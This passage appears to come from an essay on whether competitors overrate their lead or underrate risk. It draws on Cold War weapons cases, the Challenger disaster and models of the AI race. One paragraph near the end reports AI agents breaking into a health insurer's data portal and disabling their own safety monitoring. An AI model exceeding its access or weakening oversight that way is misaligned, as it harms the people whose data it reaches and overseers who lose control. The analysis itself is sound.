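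Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters on 3 December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970 (Arms Control Wonk, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009). By then the Soviet programme was well advanced. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalls that some officials had wanted to limit the Soviet Union to 360 intercontinental missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union later exceeded even 1,000, a limit Washington had considered intolerable in 1974.

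Critics doubt that Kissinger failed to foresee the consequences. A 2016 article on Arms Control Wonk argues that all the key participants knew what would happen. The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* adds that Kissinger ignored the Senate's expressed concern about MIRVs. But someone could have understood the danger of both sides having MIRVs and still have thought that this was a long way off.

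In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger gives three reasons why the American government went ahead with an offensive nuclear programme. It was the only such programme with funding during the Vietnam War, and the government didn't want to give it up. The government also doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. Finally, the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about discussing a ban. Of these reasons, only the doubt about Soviet accuracy is an example of lead optimism.

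A fair ban may also have been impossible by then. The United States had a fully developed MIRV by early 1970, the American diplomat Raymond Garthoff explains in an interview published by the National Security Archive. If both sides had stopped testing and the agreement had later collapsed, the United States could have deployed its MIRVs at once, while the Soviet Union would still have had to develop them. The American lead therefore gave both countries a reason to avoid a ban. Lead optimism probably mattered more here than in the 1946 talks, but it was one cause among several.

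### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a case of safety optimism. Unlike the other cases, it repeated the same risk many times, so the forecasts can be compared with the results. The shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

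If the engineers were right, the managers believed that the risk was a thousandth of its true size (k = 0.001). The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last had given them little reason to change their minds, because even with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there is a 79% chance that 24 flights will all succeed. The accident was much stronger evidence, since a first loss on the 25th flight is nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

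The later record also supports the engineers. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by 2005, according to a New York Times count quoted in *The numerology of risk in space flight*. If the risk of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in that many flights would be 31%, compared with less than one in a million if the risk were 1 in 100,000.

The managers may not have believed their own number. Feynman suggested that they might have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying for the programme. His other explanation, in a passage reproduced by Laboratorium (2003), was that they sincerely believed the number, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Better evidence could correct a sincere mistake, but it wouldn't stop managers from exaggerating if they already knew the truth.

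The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was most closely tied to the decision to let ordinary citizens fly, as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was one of those killed. The decision to launch that morning had a more specific cause, which was that managers overruled engineers at the company that made the booster rockets, who had warned against launching in such cold weather. A manager could have done so without believing that the overall risk was that low.

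NASA could have corrected the mistake without new research, because its own engineers already had a much better estimate. In Bénabou's model of groupthink, denial spreads from leaders to their subordinates. At NASA it apparently didn't spread to the engineers, but the managers didn't adopt the engineers' more realistic view.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, Americans made the opposite mistake and thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. In August 1957, the Soviets successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. A few weeks later, they used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then forecast a rapid build-up of Soviet missiles.

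| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 at the latest |
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time, and 75 to 125 by mid-1963 |

Public claims went further. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, when the United States would have 130. According to Military Wiki, the Soviet Union actually had four ICBMs at the time of the scare.

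The September 1961 estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), attributes the sharp reduction to new information. Much of it came from aerial and satellite photographs, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*. The analysts concluded that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few while they developed a better one. The August 1958 estimate of what Soviet industry could build may have been roughly right, but it was a poor guide to what the Soviet Union would choose to build.

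The scare began with dramatic news, which fits the theory of overreaction. But in that theory an exaggerated belief fades when little more news arrives, and this belief lasted about four years. Boastful Soviet propaganda about missile strength helped sustain it, and so did American politics. John F. Kennedy took up the issue in 1958 while preparing for re-election to the Senate, and it featured in the presidential election that he narrowly won in 1960.

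Some of those who overestimated the Soviet force also had an interest in doing so. In September 1961, when the other agencies had agreed on an estimate of 10 to 25 launchers, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force still believed there were about 50 and expected about 250 by mid-1963. The Air Force would have operated many of the missiles that America built in response. Gordin notes that the Air Force had also predicted that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared atomic weapons would make it obsolete, had predicted that this would take a long time.

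Another, more favourable explanation is that a country that fears a surprise attack may sensibly plan for the high end of a range of estimates, because having too few missiles could be much worse than having too many. It would then build as if it were pessimistic even if its best estimate was unbiased.

The CIA says that the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations struggled to make policy in response to the supposed missile gap. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), which the CIA prepared for its own use, argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. It blames the impression made by the Soviet successes of 1957, and public comparisons of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agency had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though the public figures were indeed more exaggerated than the secret ones. RealClearHistory's *Blame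 Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War. If so, the 1961 correction came too late to undo much of the effect.

### How the cases compare with the models

| Case | Mistaken belief | Did a rival know of it? | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | The American lead would last for many more years | Yes | Detection of the Soviet test |
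| German physicists | Germany was ahead in nuclear research | Probably not | The bombing of Hiroshima |
| MIRVs | The Soviet Union would be slow to catch up | Unclear | Soviet progress |
| Space Shuttle | The risk was as low as 1 in 100,000 per flight | No direct rival | The loss of Challenger |
| Missile gap | The Soviet Union was far ahead | Yes, and encouraged it | Mainly photographs |

In the AI race models, a leader that overrates its lead often takes more precautions, but none of these cases clearly shows that effect. The United States used its supposedly long lead in atomic bombs to hold out for better terms, and its lead in MIRVs to continue with the weapon. Perhaps it did so because a lead in weapons was valuable in itself. An AI developer that overrated its lead might spend the time it thought it had on safety, but it might also use the lead as the Americans did, to avoid making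 concessions.

In both cases where the Soviet Union knew the Americans were mistaken, it had reasons not to correct them. It kept quiet about its first atomic test because it feared an attack before it had a stockpile. It exaggerated its missile strength because it wanted to look stronger. The models of disclosure described earlier assume that the information developers receive about each other is accurate, but a real rival may release whatever information suits it. Photographs and detection networks were more useful than Soviet statements because they didn't depend on Soviet honesty.

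American intelligence underrated the Soviet Union in the 1940s and overrated it in the late 1950s. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence about Soviet missiles, estimated the number of ICBMs more accurately but did relatively poorly on shorter-range missiles. The errors seem to have come more from particular assumptions, such as that uranium was scarce, than from a general sense of superiority. Correcting for one past error could therefore make the next forecast worse.

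### Hindsight and the choice of cases

These cases are famous because somebody was badly wrong, so they can't show how often competitors misjudge their position. Accurate forecasts attract less attention. Gordin mentions, for example, that the United States announced China's first nuclear test in 1964 a few weeks before it happened. The September 1961 estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and a later estimate published by the State Department put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963.

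The selection may also make optimism look more common than it was. Suppose forecasters are unbiased, predicting their rivals' success too late half the time and too early the other half. A rival that succeeds years before anyone expected causes a shock and an inquiry, while one that succeeds years late may cause only relief. Historians who start from the shocks will then find mostly forecasters who were too optimistic.

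Hindsight also makes the correct evidence look more obvious than it was. The Bitterfeld calcium stands out to readers who know that the Soviet Union had the uranium. In 1947, analysts had to weigh one plant's shipments against geological surveys that seemed reliable. A decade later, taking signs of Soviet strength seriously helped produce the mistaken belief in a missile gap.

Zaidi and Dafoe stress that the early history of nuclear control is in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions, instead of drawing lessons mainly from the outcome. A fairer test of lead optimism would collect a complete set of old forecasts, including those forgotten because they were right, before looking up what happened. For example, it could use every official estimate of when a rival would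 get a certain weapon.

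## What is known about beliefs in the present AI race

Nobody can check the forecasts of today's AI developers against the archives, as historians can with old forecasts, because the race isn't over and the developers' internal forecasts are mostly secret. Their behaviour is easier to see, but it doesn't show that they are overoptimistic. They spend enormous sums on a technology that some of them call dangerous, and well-informed developers might do the same.

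### Why racing is no proof of optimism

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms with enough competitors keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that four firms are already racing. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 500 if there is one, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Even a firm certain to win would expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20. A fifth firm that stays out expects to lose 100, because it can't escape a catastrophe that the others cause. Joining with a one in five chance of winning reduces its expected loss to 84, so it joins even though it knows the risk exactly.

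A firm that wrongly believed the risk was 2% would join too. The two firms would disagree only about a ban on the whole race. The realist would welcome a ban, since losing nothing is better than losing 84, but the optimist would oppose it because it expects to gain about 10 from the race.

A firm's attitude to rules that bind everybody may therefore reveal more about its beliefs than its spending does. The clue is imperfect because a firm may support rules to improve its image or to burden its competitors. Support is also informative only if the rules would burden the firm itself. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. As Gan points out, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit their speed, so even an optimistic firm could sign it.

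Tan studies the last moments of a race between two players. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

first player = πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player = −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe cancels out, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I. With a 20% risk, a catastrophe loss D of 500 and a cost I of 20, going first is better for any prize V above 25, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 150. Tan calls the range between 25 and 150 the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe would raise the upper limit to 275 without changing the lower one.

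Safety optimism makes little difference here. If both players thought the risk was 5% instead of 20%, the lower limit would fall only from 25 to about 21. However, Tan assumes that if one player waits, the rival will deploy something equally risky. If waiting might persuade the rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

Gan's model shows how hard it is to infer beliefs from speed. At the speed Gan assumes for racing laboratories, another month of delay would lower the accumulated hazard by 0.083. (The total hazard at full speed is 1.39, or a 75% chance of catastrophe.) Laboratories whose only reason to hurry was impatience, and which ignored the harm to their rivals, would accept that delay for any reduction above 0.0075. Gan assumes that the laboratories judge the hazard correctly, and so attributes the rest of their haste to the contest for the prize.

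But laboratories that didn't care about beating anyone would choose the same speed if they believed the hazard was about 0.09 times its true size. If they believed it was half its true size, a contest less than half as strong as Gan estimates would produce that speed. Speed alone therefore can't show how much is due to the contest and how much to overoptimism.

Changes in behaviour are also hard to interpret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms that are level with each other pause when they are slightly beyond the safety threshold and race when they are far beyond it, where each further step adds less danger. An outsider who saw them stop pausing might think they had become complacent, even though their beliefs hadn't changed.

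### Testing whether firms misjudge their rivals

Economists can sometimes detect mistaken beliefs if they observe enough decisions. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) develops a test for this and applies it to McDonald's and Burger King in Britain. The test requires a factor that directly affects only one firm's profits. For example, McDonald's might find it cheaper to open a restaurant near those it already has. Burger King doesn't share that saving, so the saving should affect Burger King's decisions only by making a new McDonald's more likely.

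Suppose that in three groups of otherwise similar towns, McDonald's opens a restaurant 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. If Burger King judges these chances correctly, its expected profit from opening there should fall by equal amounts from one group to the next. If its decisions instead suggest a large fall between the first two groups and none between the last two, its beliefs don't match what McDonald's does. Aguirregabiria and Magesan found that Burger King's beliefs were biased.

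This simplified version of the test would miss a firm that underestimates each of these chances by 10 percentage points, because the steps would still be equal. Constant lead optimism could be such an error, and researchers need further assumptions to detect it.

AI is also poorly suited to such tests. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that many studies of this type use data from hundreds or thousands of local markets, whereas frontier laboratories compete in one world market and make few big decisions. Restrictions on chip exports come close to what the test requires, since they slow Chinese laboratories without directly changing American laboratories' costs, but there have been too few to provide much data. Aguirregabiria sets out what economists can learn about beliefs from firms' choices alone, from demand data, and from cost data. For AI, economists would also need to know how much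 a laboratory thinks winning is worth.

Researchers can measure optimism more directly from what companies say. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) analysed the earnings calls of American public companies and found that the growth in capital spending and research funding came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. This shows that optimism and investment go together, but not that the optimism is mistaken. Companies with good prospects have reason to be positive, and all companies want to impress their investors.

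### Claims about the lead

Statements about the American lead over China are easier to check. In June 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that China was perhaps three to six months behind. Anthropic's *2028* later described the lead as at least several months.

Most measurements compare the best closed models, which are American, with open models (those anyone can download), the best of which are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap is larger in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. In the most recent estimate, Raschka's *How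 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days.

By these measures, Sacks and Anthropic did not overestimate the lead. If anything, Sacks's estimate was low compared with the hacking results for 2025.

Some commentators have erred in the other direction, by underestimating how far open models lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that open models have "caught up" on capability and price, but estimates the lag at about 4.4 months. Dborin, in *Prediction*, half-jokingly extended a popular trend line and concluded that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured it at 93 days on that date. Dborin's wider data had shown a steady lag of just under five months. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, analysts cited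 by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". If they meant a gap of only a few weeks, it didn't stay that small.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests.

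A leader could therefore overestimate its lead by choosing a measure that favors it. In the earlier example, where complete safety takes 12 months of work and enmity is 0.6, a 3-month lead justifies 5 months of safety work. If the leader used a measure that put its lead at 6.5 months, it would plan for nearly 11 months of safety work.

All these measurements also leave out unreleased models, and they provide little information about the gaps between American companies. They do not show how long a lead will last, which is what the United States misjudged about its lead in multiple-warhead missiles. Anthropic's estimate that tighter controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months may be too optimistic, but nobody can check it yet.

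### How much AI speeds up its developers

A laboratory's view of its future lead may depend on how much it thinks AI accelerates its own research. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested this kind of belief with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task.

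The table converts the results to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by economists | 37 minutes |
| Measured result | 71 minutes |

AI made the programmers 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster, so doing the work had barely corrected their mistake. This is clear evidence of optimism, but it comes from a small group working on mature projects they knew very well.

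The programmers overrated what an hour of work with AI produced by a factor of about 1.6 (1.19/0.76). In the contest model, a developer that overrated only its own effort by that much (λ = 1.6) would spend more in a race between several companies. But a developer that thinks AI speeds up everyone equally may overestimate the pace of the whole race without overrating its own position.

The result is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI seemed to cut the time tasks took by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. The true gains were probably larger, since 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided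 tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Programmers can at least tell where AI will help most. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work. About 98% of the people METR emailed never replied. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people put their gain at 10 times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. These two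 cases don't show that the typical answer is too high.

Data from inside the leading laboratories are scarce. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On a small but growing share of working days, an engineer produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. This suggests that some engineers make large gains on some days. But these time estimates came from AI models, and nobody asked the engineers how large they believed their gains were.

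### What developers believe about the danger

Several people who build AI have publicly given high estimates of the risk. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier version of Tan's paper, reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk both put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was 5%.

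These figures are evidence against the idea that developers race because they see no danger. In the earlier bargaining example, two developers that each felt 70% sure of winning would accept an agreement if they put the risk above about 7%. Leaders who put the risk at 20% may therefore be racing because they can't get an agreement they trust.

These leaders may still be too optimistic about safety, despite the figures they give. An estimate of 20% is far too optimistic if the true risk is 50%, and far too pessimistic if it is 1%. Their public estimates may also differ from the ones they use when deciding whether to release a model. The estimates date from 2023 and 2024, so they may have changed.

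Developers' comparisons of their own safety with their rivals' are more suspicious. Tan argues that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have each justified moving fast with the belief that they would handle the technology more safely than others. If they hold such beliefs, some of them must be wrong. But Tan infers the beliefs from the reasons they gave in public. Altman's include helping society adapt gradually and keeping AI out of authoritarian hands, neither of which requires OpenAI to be safer than Anthropic.

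This mistake would matter a great deal in Tan's game. Suppose each player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With the numbers used above, each player would think that letting the rival deploy adds 0.1 × 500 = 50 to the expected loss from a catastrophe. That is more than the cost of deploying, so each would rush to go first even if the prize were worthless. Tan points out that a frightening accident could make matters worse, because the more a player fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to keep a less careful rival from deploying.

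By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two other cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

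It is hard to say whether these incidents contradict what OpenAI had promised. Before OpenAI deploys a highly capable system, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. None of the disclosed incidents came close to that.

A promise of this kind is also not a forecast. Finding 19 such cases would mean OpenAI had been too optimistic if it had privately expected five, but too pessimistic if it had expected 40. Because companies largely choose what to disclose, a company that looks harder for problems and publishes more of them may appear less safe than one that keeps quiet.

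### Staff, experts and the public

People who work on AI expect more from it than the public does. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

Staff at AI companies may know more about what is coming, or people with high expectations may be more likely to join one. Staff also have a financial interest in the technology's success. The gap alone doesn't show which group is wrong, and this may not be clear until 2030.

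Outside experts gave later dates, but they were answering a harder question. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. A person could consistently accept these dates and still expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

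Forecasts of AI have erred in both directions, so there is no general rule that people expect too much or too little of it. In a tournament the same institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Also in 2025, experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help the programmers in METR's study.

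High expectations of the technology are also different from lead optimism and safety optimism. Anthropic's staff could be right about 2030 and still overestimate their company's lead. Someone who expects slow progress could make a race more dangerous by assuming there is plenty of time to work on safety.

### The missing data

Only the belief about productivity has clearly proved too optimistic, and only for a small group of programmers in early 2025 and the experts who made forecasts about them. The evidence on the American lead doesn't show a bias among the officials and companies who have stated a figure. People still disagree about whether developers underestimate the danger, because nobody knows the true risk.

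Better evidence would not be hard to collect. METR recommends that AI companies survey their own staff with carefully defined questions, and ask managers as well as the people whose work is being judged. It also wants to question the respondents to its own survey again. The median respondent expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, a forecast that can be compared with respondents' estimates at that time.

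Lead optimism would be the easiest to detect. Suppose an independent assessor privately asked each of five laboratories for its chance of having the best model in a year. If each said 40%, the answers would add up to 200%, and the assessor would know that the laboratories were too optimistic as a group.

To test their beliefs about safety, laboratories could record before each release how many incidents of a given kind they expect, and an outsider could later count them by the same definition. After a few releases, comparing the two numbers would show whether a laboratory regularly underestimates everyday failures. Its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would remain untested, because a catastrophe could have different causes.
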